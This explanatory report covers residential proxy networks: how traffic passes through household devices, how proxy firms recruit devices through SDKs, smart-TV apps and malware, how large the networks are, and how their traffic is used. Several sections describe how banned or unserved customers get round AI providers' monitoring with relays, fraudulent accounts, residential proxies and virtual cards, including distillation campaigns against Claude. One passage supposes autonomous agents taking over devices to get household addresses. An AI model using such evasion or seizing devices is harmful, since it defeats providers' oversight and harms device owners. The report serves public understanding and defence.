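# Residential proxy networks and the monitoring of AI use

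## What is a residential proxy, and what does it hide from an AI provider?

A residential proxy is a service that sends a customer's internet traffic through someone else's home or mobile connection, so websites receive the request from that connection's internet address instead of the customer's. Customers use residential proxies to compare prices across countries, check where advertisements appear, copy web pages in bulk, commit fraud, or reach services that would otherwise block them. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), a public warning, lists streaming boxes, digital picture frames, phones, tablets and routers among the devices that carry the traffic. Some of the devices' owners agreed to this, while others don't know it is happening.

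*Explaining residential proxy* (Rijo, 2026) dates the residential proxy business to 2014, when Luminati Networks, now called Bright Data, began selling access to the internet connections of people who had installed Hola, a free privacy tool.

AI providers, the companies that run AI models and sell access to them over the internet, use IP addresses much as other websites do, to estimate where a user is and to notice odd logins. A residential proxy interferes with both uses. How much else it interferes with depends on what the provider can see besides the address.

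### The path of one request

An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection, rather than a person, to the servers it contacts. Every request carries one so that the server can reply. In a typical home, the laptop, phones and television have private addresses that work only within the house. *Tracking the Big NAT across Europe and the U.S* (2017) describes how the router translates these into an address from the internet company's network. Servers outside the house see that one address for all the devices, so traffic from a proxy program running on the television comes from the same address as the family's own browsing.

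Suppose a customer in Madrid wants to open a chatbot from what looks like a home in Ohio.

1. The customer's computer connects to the gateway, the proxy company's server that receives customers' traffic and assigns it to household devices. The login doubles as an order form: according to Rijo, the username can specify a country, a city or a particular network operator.
2. The gateway picks an exit node in Ohio, meaning the household device whose address the destination will see. Software on that device keeps a connection to the gateway, which Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, call a tunnel flow. The request comes down this tunnel.
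3. The exit node opens a second connection, to the AI provider's server, and the home router gives it the household's address.
4. The customer's browser and the provider's server set up an encrypted session through the whole chain. The gateway and the exit node pass along data that they cannot read.
5. The provider's answer travels to the house in Ohio, up the tunnel to the gateway, and on to Madrid.

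The fourth step has an exception. A proxy can impersonate the destination and read the traffic if it holds a certificate that the customer's computer trusts, as *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) explains. Without such a certificate, the proxy company relays encrypted traffic that it can't read.

Engineers call this arrangement "back-connect". *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (Clark, Guan and Liao, 2026) describes it as the usual design among commercial services. The main alternative is a "direct" design, common in China, that exposes the exit node to the customer. Back-connect dates back to at least 2016, when *Tunneling for Transparency* described Luminati's traffic passing through a company server before it reached a Hola user's device.

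With a gateway in the middle and an encrypted session, the parties can log quite different things.

| Party | Customer's own address | Destination | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy company, at the gateway | Yes, with the login | Yes | No |
| Exit node | No, only the gateway's | Yes | No |
| Household's internet company | No, only the gateway's | Yes | No |
| AI provider | No, only the household's | It is the destination | Yes |

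Researchers have tested what an exit node can see by running exit nodes themselves. Huang and colleagues signed up with three services that pay people for spare bandwidth (PacketStream, IPRoyal and Honeygain) and recorded more than 116 million traffic flows to 188,000 destination addresses. They also counted 549,000 distinct spam emails, so some customers evidently send unencrypted traffic, which anyone running the exit node can read. Qurium's *The uncomfortable truth behind 10 million Popa proxy requests* describes a similar exercise that recorded the destinations, ports and timing of over 10 million requests on the Popa network in a few days.

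Only the gateway's operator can routinely match a customer to a destination, so its records are the obvious place to look when tracing a request. But more than one firm may hold those records. NetNut, also called Popa, is one of the largest networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that NetNut lets other companies sell its network under their own brands, a practice called white-labelling. Operators who lose devices also buy capacity from competitors. As a result, the company the customer paid may not know which house the traffic left from.

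### Why a household address is worth paying for

The address ranges of hosting and cloud companies are public, so a website can look up an incoming address, find that it belongs to a data centre, and refuse the connection. The site loses few visitors this way, since few people browse from data centres.

Household addresses are harder to block. *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, gives several reasons. Internet companies regularly reassign home addresses, so a bad reputation soon attaches to the wrong family. Browsing habits differ so much between homes that there is no normal pattern to compare against. A device may also carry a stranger's traffic one minute and its owner's the next, so blocking it affects both. Even if nobody blocks the address, this mixing of traffic can harm the householder. Whittaker (2026)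 mentions a possible visit from the FBI in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*.

Proxy companies screen exit nodes to protect the quality of what they sell. When Huang and colleagues first tried to run exit nodes on cloud servers, all three services rejected the machines because of their IP addresses. All three accepted servers at a US university, and two accepted virtual servers in China that the team had rented from sellers who advertised them as being in residential networks. "Residential" therefore describes how a network is classified, and some residential proxies run on servers outside homes.

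Proxy services can rotate a customer through thousands of household addresses, changing the exit node between requests or after a set time. If the address changes with every request, a program that copies a million pages looks like many households reading a few pages each, and it never reaches a limit on requests per address. Rotation that fast works poorly for anything that requires a login, because an account whose location changes every few seconds looks stolen. Services therefore also offer "sticky" sessions, which keep the same address for a while. These last five or ten minutes in the services that Huang and colleagues describe, and commonly one minute to two hours according to Rijo.

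Residential proxy pools are large. Huang and colleagues sent 58.5 million test requests through PacketStream and IPRoyal to their own servers and counted 2.1 million distinct addresses. The number of devices was probably lower, since one home can have several addresses over time.

Most services charge by the amount of data transferred. Rijo cites an August 2026 survey of ten providers that found advertised prices between $0.49 and $4.90 per gigabyte. These charges add up when customers copy images and web pages in bulk, but they are very small for conversations with an AI model. A million characters of plain English is about a megabyte, which costs half a cent to transfer at the highest advertised rate, not counting the extra data used to load a web page.

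### VPNs, data-centre proxies and Tor

A commercial VPN (virtual private network) encrypts the customer's traffic as far as the VPN company's server, which forwards it from its own address, usually in a data centre. A data-centre proxy does much the same for a single program's traffic. Both hide the customer's address from the destination as thoroughly as a residential proxy does, but the destination can more easily tell that the traffic came through an intermediary.

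Tor, a free anonymity network, protects users from its own operators much better than a residential proxy does. It passes each request through three routers. *The fifteen year struggle of decentralizing privacy-enhancing technology* (2014) explains that the first router is in direct contact with the user and only the last can observe the destination. No single router can observe both, whereas a residential proxy's gateway can. But Tor's software downloads a directory of the network's routers, and a website can use the same directory to block them. A residential proxy makes the user's traffic look like it comes from an ordinary home connection, but the user stays anonymous only as long as the proxy company doesn't disclose what it knows.

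Appearing to connect from a household matters less for some kinds of AI access than for others. A person chatting in a browser normally connects from a home, an office or a phone. But a business that calls a model from its own software, through the provider's programming interface (API), often does so from rented cloud servers, so the provider should expect a data-centre address. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a researcher in a country Anthropic does not serve who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using rented US servers rather than a household connection.

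### What the provider still receives

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives a good idea of what reaches a provider from an ordinary user of a chatbot. Grouped by kind, it comes to this:

- the IP address, and the general area that OpenAI infers from it
- the account, with a name, contact details, date of birth and login credentials
- payment information and past transactions
- traits of the device and its software, such as the operating system, browser type and settings, device identifiers and time zone
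- the date and time of each request
- the content: prompts, files, images and whatever else the user uploads

A residential proxy replaces the user's IP address. The user gave the provider the account and payment details directly, and the browser sends the device traits and prompts inside the encrypted session, where the proxy cannot alter them. In the example above, the browser's clock is still set to Madrid. Routing traffic through the proxy adds some delay, which matters for detecting proxies, but it does not change the hours when the user works or the rhythm of the requests.

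The information a provider collects varies with the product. OpenAI's policy does not cover content it processes for business customers through the API, where separate agreements apply, and a program calling an API has no browser settings to reveal. Some providers also ask for information that a residential proxy does not hide. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy includes identity-verification data, which in some contexts includes a template of the user's facial geometry.

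If someone opens ten accounts through ten different household connections but pays for them all with one card, the provider can still link the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a set of accounts used by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The accounts shared payment methods and had coordinated timing, which suggested that they were splitting one workload. Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. The case doesn't test residential proxies, because Anthropic also relied on IP address correlation, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, observations from industry partners to attribute the campaigns in the report. But it does show that payment methods and timing can help link accounts, and a residential proxy doesn't hide either of them.

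### The other thing called a proxy

In that report, Anthropic attributes the access to "commercial proxy services", meaning businesses that resell access to AI models, not residential proxies. Anthropic also calls them "transfer stations", and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, calls them "proxy servers". The term used here is "relay", meaning a service that pools accounts with AI providers and resells access to them.

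A residential proxy hides a customer's network location but leaves their account visible to the AI provider. A relay also hides who the customer is, because it submits their prompts to the provider under one of its own accounts. The name, payment card, software and address that the provider records all belong to the relay's operation. The provider receives only the real customer's prompts and some indication of when they were working, mixed with those of other customers. Anthropic investigated one account that had sent tens of thousands of messages within days and found more than a dozen unrelated customers behind it.

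A residential proxy's operator usually cannot read customers' prompts and answers, but a relay's operator can read all of them because the customer's encrypted session ends at the relay. Anthropic reports that relay operators often save these exchanges without users' knowledge, and that some sell them.

The shared name makes figures easy to misread. For example, Anthropic describes a single "proxy network" that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts (accounts opened with false details or taken from their owners). That figure doesn't show how many homes, if any, carried the traffic.

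A relay can also use residential proxies, because thousands of accounts that all log in from one rack of servers are easy to spot. A prompt then goes from the customer to the relay, and through a gateway and an exit node to the AI provider, which sees the relay's account and a household's IP address. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. These tools disguise where the connection comes from, who holds the account and who pays, but they don't change what the prompts contain. Some of the accounts through which Alibaba reached Claude also passed on requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, another Chinese company. Anthropic takes this as evidence that different organisations often use the same relays.

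Three groups have an interest in such cover. Companies that collect web data, including data for training AI models, often need no account on the sites they copy, so their address is most of what could identify them, and a residential proxy alone provides much of the cover they need. People and companies that an AI provider has banned, or does not serve in their location, also need an account and a means of payment, which relays can help with. Autonomous AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, are so far only a possible third group. To use a household address, an agent would have to get it as other customers do, with a login and money, or take over the devices itself.

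## Where do the home connections come from?

A proxy company that sells access to home IP addresses needs software running on devices in people's homes. It can pay the owner to install the software, pay an app developer to include it in a game or a VPN, get it onto TV boxes before they are sold, or infect a device the owner already has. A website or AI provider can't tell these routes apart from the IP address, but they differ a good deal for the owner.

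| Route | What the owner learns | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that pay for bandwidth | That the app shares the connection, but often little about what passes through it | The owner |
| Free phone and computer apps, including VPNs | Anything from a consent screen to nothing | The app's developer |
| Smart-TV apps | Typically one consent screen, which the user answers with a remote control | The developer, sometimes the proxy company itself |
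| TV boxes with the software already installed | Usually nothing | The seller, from the owner; what proxy companies pay is less clear |
| Malware | Nothing | The botnet's operator |

### Apps that pay the user

People who install apps such as Honeygain or PacketStream deliberately agree to share their internet connection for money. The pay can be low compared with the resale price. Silent Push's *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product* reports that Peer2Profit recruits the users and a second company, Astroproxy, resells their bandwidth for up to 27 times what they were paid. Some people host whole machines at home. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, quotes a person who said a company called DSL Root paid $250 a month to keep its equipment in their home, on separate internet lines that the company also paid for.

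People who agree to share bandwidth may not know what they have agreed to. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026), a study by the security company Gen, reports a survey of US consumers. In it, 17.2% said they used an app that rewards them for sharing bandwidth, but only 8.8% of respondents could correctly identify how residential proxies work. Once the survey had explained the practice, 76.5% said it would worry them if outsiders used their home connection this way.

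People who share their home connections may also be surprised by the traffic they carry. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an investigation by the Digital Citizens Alliance, a US non-profit, into services including Honeygain. The investigators saw shared connections carry traffic to entities in China and Russia, including some traffic tied to a bank under US sanctions.

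The owner is not the only party with a say. Internet providers often forbid customers to resell their bandwidth, according to Lumen, a US company that runs part of the internet's backbone. Lumen also gives the example of someone who connects to a coffee shop's Wi-Fi with a phone that runs a proxy app. The shop's connection then carries strangers' traffic without the shop's consent.

### Apps that pay the developer

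Recruiting users one at a time is slow, but one deal with a popular app can bring in a very large number of devices. The app maker is paid to add a bandwidth-sharing SDK (software development kit), which is code that turns the user's device into an exit node. Google's threat researchers, quoted in Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026), call such SDKs "the key to any residential proxy network".

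The offer suits developers of free apps with many users and little income. QuoIntelligence's *Residential Proxies Hide Inside Everyday Apps. Users Carry the Risk* (2026) found proxy companies emailing developers, soliciting in developer communities, posting advertisements for apps with large active audiences, and joining discussions about making money from apps. They promise passive income without additional advertising. One of these companies, Massive, says it paid developers more than $2 million in 2025. It tells developers that the SDK is "invisible to users", but also says the code runs only after the user opts in.

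What the user learns depends on both the proxy company, which may write the consent text, and the app developer, who has to show it. Massive tells developers that they control when and how the prompt appears. Bright Data's *Tizen SDK Integration Guide*, written for makers of Samsung TV apps, supplies a paragraph for the app's terms of service stating that the user may choose to be a "peer" on Bright Data's network in return for some premium features.

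KrebsOnSecurity (2026) cites the security company Infoblox, which found proxy SDKs in mostly ordinary apps, including free VPNs, streaming apps, screensavers, PDF viewers and programs that remind people to take a break. Many people install a VPN to keep their IP address private, but a VPN with a proxy SDK lets strangers use that address.

One app can also supply home connections to several networks. Qurium (2026) examined MediaGet, a program for downloading films and music, and found that it bundled SDKs from Bright Data, AnyIP and Soax as well as Popa, the software behind NetNut's network. Four proxy businesses could therefore sell the same household's connection.

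### Inside Bright Data's SDK

Bright Data says it runs the world's largest residential proxy network and that the people in it have consented. In June 2026, the security company Include Security published *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node*, in which the researcher buchodi examines how the company's SDK works and what the consent covers.

The technical findings come mostly from the iPhone version, which the researcher reverse-engineered. The Hacker News (2026) sets out what happens after the user has opted in:

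1. When the app opens, the SDK downloads its configuration from a Bright Data server. The server checks only the app's public identifier and version, so anyone can download the same configuration.
2. The SDK opens a channel to Bright Data, through which the device receives instructions to fetch pages from other websites. The researcher found no real authentication on this channel.
3. The device fetches the pages over the home connection. It can do so in the background while its owner watches something or makes a call, as long as the battery isn't low.

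On iPhones, this traffic bypassed any VPN the owner had set up, and some standard tools for monitoring apps missed part of the activity. Bright Data called the VPN behaviour an unintended bug and said it was changing the software to stop it. These findings may not apply to televisions, for which the study relies on the platforms that Bright Data supports, its list of partners and earlier reporting.

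The public partner list included PlayWorks Digital, which says its games reach about 250 million homes with TVs, and CloudTV, whose software comes on more than 125 brands of television. It also included the company behind the messaging app Viber. A listing shows only that a company worked with Bright Data at some point, so adding up these audiences would not give the number of exit nodes.

The sharpest criticism is about the amount of traffic. Petflix, an app for Roku TV devices, asked users to let Bright Data "occasionally" use the device's free resources and IP address, but the SDK's configuration allowed up to 200 gigabytes a month over Wi-Fi. In a few countries, including Uzbekistan and Oman, it set much higher limits and let devices keep relaying until the battery was almost flat. Bright Data said that those rules were temporary, that it had removed them, and that it no longer supports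 Roku.

Bright Data disputes that its users don't know what they accepted. The company told The Hacker News that its opt-in screen names Bright Data and links to the privacy policy and licence, and that users can opt out in two steps and keep the app either way. It says the SDK contacts only approved domains, collects no personal data or browsing history, and pauses when the device is busy or low on battery. It also points to a report by the accounting firm PwC and to several security certifications.

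The company says average traffic is around 50 megabytes a day on Wi-Fi, or 1.5 gigabytes a month. That is less than a hundredth of the 200-gigabyte limit in the configuration. Both figures can be correct, because one is an average and the other a maximum. But someone who agreed to "occasional" use could not have known from that word that the limit was so high.

At the advertised prices that Rijo collected, $0.49 to $4.90 per gigabyte, the average household's 1.5 gigabytes a month sells for roughly 75 cents to $7. The developer's share comes out of that, which helps explain why proxy companies want apps with millions of users.

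### A fish tank on the television

A television suits a proxy company better than a phone does. It is always plugged in, it usually has a fast connection without a data limit, and it can stay online on standby all night. People rarely check what it is doing. Buchodi adds that a consent notice is harder to read when people can only scroll with the arrow keys on a remote.

Spur, a company that tracks proxies, downloaded 6,038 TV apps from the LG and Samsung stores. It unpacked each app and searched its files for known traces of proxy SDKs, such as particular file names and service names (Sutter, 2026, *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies*). It found proxy code in 2,058 apps. Help Net Security's *Residential proxy SDKs are hiding in LG and Samsung smart TV apps* gives the shares as 42.5% on LG and 26.9% on Samsung.

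These percentages are shares of the apps on offer, so a little-used clock app counts as much as a popular game. The study doesn't measure how many people installed the apps or accepted the prompt, so the 42% figure for LG doesn't show that 42% of LG televisions were exit nodes.

Bright Data had published 367 of the apps itself, under three versions of its name, and Honeygain, a subsidiary of the proxy company Oxylabs, had published 16. Sutter thinks some of these fish tanks, clocks and simple games exist mainly to run the SDK. If so, the percentages are high partly because proxy companies added their own apps to the stores, and they are weaker evidence of how many independent developers took money to include the SDK.

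Spur also found that the consent screens of three SDKs all disclosed that the proxy could keep running after the user closed the app, but none requested consent again later. In a Pac-Man game for Samsung televisions, users could either watch advertisements or let Bright Data use the connection. This is a real choice with a clear benefit, but the person holding the remote, who may be a child, makes it for the whole household.

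Sutter notes that Amazon bans such apps on its devices and that Roku reportedly does too. After the study, LG told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that it would suspend apps whose developers didn't remove the proxy option, and Samsung also took action against such apps. Bright Data replied that it complies with both manufacturers' terms and that every user opts in "through a dedicated screen".

In its reply to Spur, Massive accepted that device owners have no practical way to verify what the proxy is doing, and said this was partly by design. It used to offer sliders for how much of the device's resources the proxy could use, but people set them so high that their connections stopped working properly, and then blamed the product. Massive now offers only an on-off switch.

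### TV boxes and infected devices

Proxy networks also get free use of home connections through cheap streaming boxes, a different product from the smart TVs in Spur's study. The boxes run unofficial versions of Android, are sold under thousands of brand and model names, and are advertised as offering hundreds of subscription channels for a single payment. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that most of the no-name boxes on major shopping sites either come with proxy software installed or require the buyer to install an app containing it to get the promised channels.

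Malware infects the remaining devices. Lumen finds that smaller botnets tend to infect home routers with security flaws, especially models that no longer get updates. Their operators need few devices because they let customers choose an address in, for example, a certain city. Lumen compares them to estate agents, for whom location sets the price. Large services compete on volume and grow mainly through SDKs and tampered Android apps.

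A device can become an exit node even if its owner avoids pirated apps. SmartTube is a free, open-source program for watching YouTube on televisions. Qurium traced proxy code to versions released from June 2025 onwards, after someone had compromised the software. The problem came to light only that November, when Google's Android security software flagged the app.

### How IPIDEA and NetNut were put together

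Until Google acted against it in January 2026, IPIDEA was perhaps the largest residential proxy network. It obtained devices through four SDKs called Castar, Earn, Hex and Packet, which shared code and control servers although their names looked unrelated. IPIDEA paid developers for each download, according to The Hacker News (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google found the SDKs in more than 600 Android apps, and there were also versions for iPhones, Windows and LG televisions.

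The control system had two tiers. A newly enrolled device contacted a first-tier server, which returned a list of second-tier servers. The device then checked in with one of those at intervals to collect traffic to forward. Synthient's *IPIDEA ISP*, a profile by another company that tracks proxies, puts the second tier at more than 5,000 servers. The operator can therefore replace the servers that carry the traffic without updating the apps in people's homes.

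Customers bought access through brands such as 922 Proxy, Luna Proxy and PIA S5 Proxy, and IST counts 13 such brands. A buyer comparing several of them might have been choosing between websites that sold access to the same pool of devices.

IPIDEA and Google give different accounts of consent. IPIDEA told its partners that apps must show a pop-up when they first start, explaining that the device may act as an exit node, according to iTnews' *Global proxy operator IPIDEA denies Google's malicious intent allegations*. SecurityWeek quotes Google as finding that many of the malicious apps it analysed "did not disclose that they enrolled devices". Both statements can be true if IPIDEA had this rule but didn't enforce it. Developers who are paid per download also have little reason to show a notice that might put people off.

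NetNut belongs to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq. The FBI seized NetNut's domains in July 2026. Security researchers link NetNut to Popa, a family of proxy software. Synthient's *Popa* traces the family back to 2020, when an early version was called Moneytiser. A device running Popa first contacts a server to check whether it should join the network. If so, the device receives a list of relay servers and connects to them. Qurium identified nearly 5,000 samples of Popa software, 46 control domains and more than 300 servers behind them.

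Popa reached homes by nearly every route described so far. Qurium found it in dozens of pirate streaming apps and in RoboVPN, a consumer VPN from a business that Alarum owns. It also served as a plug-in for Vo1d, a botnet of Android TV boxes. Vo1d infected and managed each box, and could later add Popa to turn it into an exit node. The network as a whole is therefore hard to classify as a botnet or an SDK, since the same code can reach a home because an app's developer agreed to include it or through an infection.

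Synthient examined more than 20 app publishers, and none asked the user for consent. The most recent version of Popa has an optional consent prompt, but the apps in the sample didn't use it and began relaying traffic as soon as they started. Synthient cautions that its sample may not represent every version.

To test the link with NetNut, Synthient enrolled one of its own devices by running the Popa software on it. It then sent a request with a distinctive label to NetNut's gateway. The request came out of the enrolled device and arrived at a server Synthient also controlled. This is good evidence that at least some Popa devices carried traffic for NetNut's customers. As Synthient acknowledges, the test doesn't establish who put the software into each app or whether NetNut knew.

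Alarum rejects the word "botnet" and says its SDKs share bandwidth without compromising the device. It also says NetNut places significant emphasis on notice and consent. Moishi Kramer, an executive who helped build NetNut, told KrebsOnSecurity that his former company NinjaTech had developed Popa to run only after a user consented, and had sold and licensed the code to others about five years earlier. He said neither he nor NetNut operates the Popa infrastructure. Synthient's test is hard to reconcile with a complete separation between NetNut and Popa, though the link could be indirect, through a reseller or a licensee.

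White-labelling extended NetNut's reach beyond its own brand. Lumen counted about 400 NetNut gateways, which sent some of their traffic to Popa and some to a separate botnet with close to 400,000 addresses a day. Lumen finds that most large providers run their own botnet and also resell access to other companies' devices. An operator with 500,000 devices can therefore offer a service with five million, and still earn a profit on the borrowed ones.

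Reselling also makes promises about consent less reliable. A provider may know how it recruited its own devices, but it has to rely on a supplier's claims about the devices that supplier provides, and the supplier may be reselling too.

### Kimwolf: from one device to the rest of the house

A home router normally blocks strangers on the internet from directly contacting the printer, cameras or television. An exit node is already behind the router. If a proxy customer requests a private address inside the home instead of a public website, and the proxy company doesn't block the request, the exit node will connect the customer to another device in the house.

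The operators of Kimwolf used this weakness to go through IPIDEA's proxy connections into the home networks of people who owned TV boxes, where they infected other Android-based devices. In January 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that Kimwolf had spread to more than two million devices. Its operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or network offline by flooding it with traffic.

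Lumen notes that Kimwolf's operators got past the proxy networks' gateways and took over the devices, instead of renting the networks in the ordinary way. The infected devices then became a source of new proxies. According to Lumen, one provider whose website uses the word "ethical" six times used Kimwolf to increase its stock.

Proxy companies can block requests to private addresses, and many of the larger ones took steps to do so after Kimwolf. Synthient's founder told KrebsOnSecurity that resellers were much slower. In its study of TV apps, Spur found a list of forbidden private addresses in the Bright Data code it examined, but no comparable list in its samples from Massive and Honeygain. Massive said its controls are mainly on its servers. Oxylabs, which owns Honeygain, said that it filters at both ends and that updates can take time to pass through the app stores.

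A block on the proxy company's servers may work, but the household can't check that it exists or notice if it fails. So even an owner who knowingly agreed to share bandwidth depends on the company to keep its customers away from the other devices on the home network.

### How many homes are there?

Published sizes differ by a factor of a hundred or more, partly because they count different things.

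| Network | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bright Data | More than 400 million | Addresses, as the company advertises them |
| Bright Data, from its SDK | More than 150 million | Addresses, as the company advertises them |
| Oxylabs | More than 175 million | Addresses, as the company advertises them |
| Bright Data, on Windows | 1.47 million | Active users among the computers that Gen protects, September 2026 |
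| More than 30 malicious networks | Nearly 20 million | Distinct addresses that Lumen sees in a day |
| IPIDEA | Close to 10 million | Distinct addresses that Lumen sees in a day |
| Popa | At least 2 million | Devices, in Google's estimate before the seizure |

The figure of 175 million comes from Oxylabs' sales page *Buy Fast Residential Proxies*. The company also says there that everyone in its network is informed, has consented and is paid fairly.

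Much of the gap between the number of addresses and the number of devices arises because home addresses change over time. Suppose a network has one million devices, each in a different home, and every home gets a new address every three days (a figure chosen only for illustration). The network has one million addresses at any given moment. Over a full day, an observer would record about 1.33 million, because a third of the homes change address. Over 30 days each home uses ten addresses, so the total reaches ten million. Over a year it could reach about 122 million, with no new devices.

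Address counts only approximate the number of exit nodes. Internet companies reuse addresses, so one that belonged to an exit node on Monday may belong to a different one on Friday, and an observer would count the two nodes as one. Exit nodes in the same home also share an address, which lowers the count further. But people throw away old televisions and delete apps, so a total that a company has built up over a year includes many homes that have since left the network.

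On the same assumption, about 3.3 million devices would be enough to produce 400 million addresses in a year. An advertised total is therefore a poor guide to the number of homes a customer could use today unless the company also states the period over which it counted. The 3.3 million figure is an illustration, not an estimate of Bright Data's real size.

Gen's count of 1.47 million Bright Data users, by contrast, is a minimum, because it covers only recognisable Windows programs on computers with Gen's security software. It leaves out phones, televisions and SDKs inside other apps. Lumen's figure of nearly 20 million can't settle the matter either, because Lumen counts only networks it considers malicious, and only the part of their traffic it can observe.

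Observers disagree even about the size of a single network. Lumen's researchers estimate that Popa has between 1.5 and 2.5 million addresses a day, in line with Google's estimate. Nokia Deepfield, the network-security arm of the telecoms manufacturer, watched 26 of at least 359 relay servers and saw 750,000 addresses in 24 hours. Scaling that up to all the relays gives more than ten million, assuming that the other relays were equally busy and that no device used more than one. The second assumption may not hold, because Synthient's analysis shows that Popa gives each device a list of relays.

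Adding up the sizes of different networks also counts some addresses more than once. Muncaster reports that the Digital Citizens Alliance tracked 26 million residential addresses over 30 days and found nearly half of them with more than one provider. Reselling could explain the overlap, as could apps that contain several SDKs and devices with several infections.

Police figures also need careful reading. When Dutch police disrupted a service called ASOCKS, they said it had 17 million addresses. Lumen had tracked the botnet behind it and found an average of 100,000 to 200,000. Resold devices might explain some of the difference, and so might devices changing addresses over time. If each device got a new address every three days, 150,000 devices would use 17 million addresses in about eleven months.

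## How much of the traffic is data collection for AI?

Published studies of residential proxy traffic don't give a figure for AI data collection. Researchers can see which websites the exit nodes contact, but not what customers do with the pages. A program that copies ten thousand product pages could be comparing prices or gathering text to train a model, and the requests would look the same. The traffic in these studies appears to be a mixture of scraping (copying web pages automatically), advertising fraud, spam and attempts to break into accounts. AI companies have added to the demand, partly by buying from firms that scrape for them, but their share isn't public.

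### Getting under a limit on each address

Websites that try to prevent scraping often block data-centre addresses and limit how many pages each remaining address can load. For example, an online shop with a million product pages might let each address load 100 an hour, more than almost any person would read.

A scraper with one address would need 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. With 10,000 exit nodes, it could finish in an hour without exceeding the limit. If it spread the work over a day, each exit node would load about four pages an hour, similar to a person doing a little online shopping.

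The shop could cut its limit to three pages an hour, but that would frustrate real customers, and the scraper could stay under the new limit by spreading its requests over 100,000 exit nodes, each loading ten pages a day. Strict limits do even more damage where many households share one address. *Are all residential proxy services criminal organizations?* (2025), a report by hCaptcha, which sells protection against bots, gives the example of 100 customers behind a single address, a common arrangement in Latin America and Asia. hCaptcha also says that each address in an attack may make only one malicious request a day. The shop can still notice a million extra page loads in its total traffic, but it can't use the counts per address to work out which visitors to turn away.

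Scraping text this way is cheap. If each page has 100 kilobytes of text, the whole job comes to 100 gigabytes, which would cost $49 to $490 at the August 2026 prices that Rijo collected. Copying the images too would cost many times more.

AI companies have the same reason as other scrapers to want household IP addresses. According to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*, AI companies began using bots to collect newly published pages for training, and website operators responded by blocking known corporate and data-centre addresses, which pushed some towards residential proxies.

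### What researchers found in the traffic

The headline percentages from four sources measure different things. *Resident Evil* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2019) was the first large study of residential proxies and used data from 2017. Huang and colleagues recorded the traffic through their own exit nodes in the second half of 2022. hCaptcha made an estimate for several large services in 2025. Synthient's *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?* concentrates on the Popa network in 2026.

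| Study | Traffic studied | Main category | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues | 67 programs on home computers | Advertising | 75% | The 1,000 destinations with the most traffic |
| Huang and colleagues | PacketStream, IPRoyal and Honeygain | Shopping | 29% | Web connections |
| Huang and colleagues | The same | Business and consumer services | 23% | Web data, in bytes |
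| Synthient | Popa | Video and media | 41% | Domains that customers contacted |
| hCaptcha | Several large services | "Blackhat or greyhat" activity | 30% to 95% | Requests on any given day |

Mi and colleagues bought access to five services, including Luminati, and sent 62 million requests through them to their own servers. The team made up a different web address for each request. Meanwhile, a security company was logging traffic from suspicious programs on its customers' computers, and 5,895 of its log entries matched the team's requests. These entries came from 67 programs, which must therefore have been working as exit nodes. The team then examined about five million log entries from 4,141 devices to see what else those programs had contacted.

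Search engines (8% of the busiest destinations) and shops (7%) came next after advertising. The team suspected that customers were manipulating search rankings or promoting products, because a gigabyte cost at least $15 and few people would pay that for ordinary shopping.

This sample probably overstates abuse. It includes only programs that a security company already considered suspicious, and anti-virus tools flagged 50 of the 67 as malicious. Huang and colleagues also point out that such programs may do more than relay customers' traffic. If a program loaded advertisements to make money for its maker, the study would have counted that traffic as proxy traffic.

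Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by running the exit nodes themselves, which let them separate customers' requests from the proxy software's own messages. Of the 1,000 web domains that customers contacted most, 328 belonged to shops. Instagram and YouTube together accounted for almost 14% of the data. Some of the traffic came in bursts. On one day in November 2022, a single exit node made 78,405 connections to a login system of the US phone company AT&T.

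The results depend heavily on whether one counts connections or bytes, so a study of scraping could make the same customer look large or small. Amazon's Japanese shop, for example, received 8.7% of the connections but only 1.2% of the data, presumably because each request fetched little.

The team called most of the traffic to popular websites suspicious, partly because of the price. A VPN with unlimited data cost $6 a month, while IPRoyal charged $7 for one gigabyte, so a person who only wanted privacy had little reason to choose IPRoyal. This is a good argument that the traffic wasn't private browsing, but it doesn't distinguish fraud from lawful price comparison, which also needs many addresses and sends a lot of requests to the same shops. More than 98% of the data was encrypted web traffic, so the team usually knew which site a customer had contacted but not what the customer did there.

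Some other findings are harder to explain innocently. Besides the spam, exit nodes in China carried visits to 73 sensitive systems there, including control panels for power plants, water systems and airports. None of these systems had a domain name, so visitors must have known the exact numerical address, and only 39 appeared in a search engine for internet-connected devices.

About 82% of the data came from PacketStream exit nodes in the United States, so the study describes that service much better than the other two. It also provides almost no evidence about the current demand for AI data, because the recording ended on 31 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

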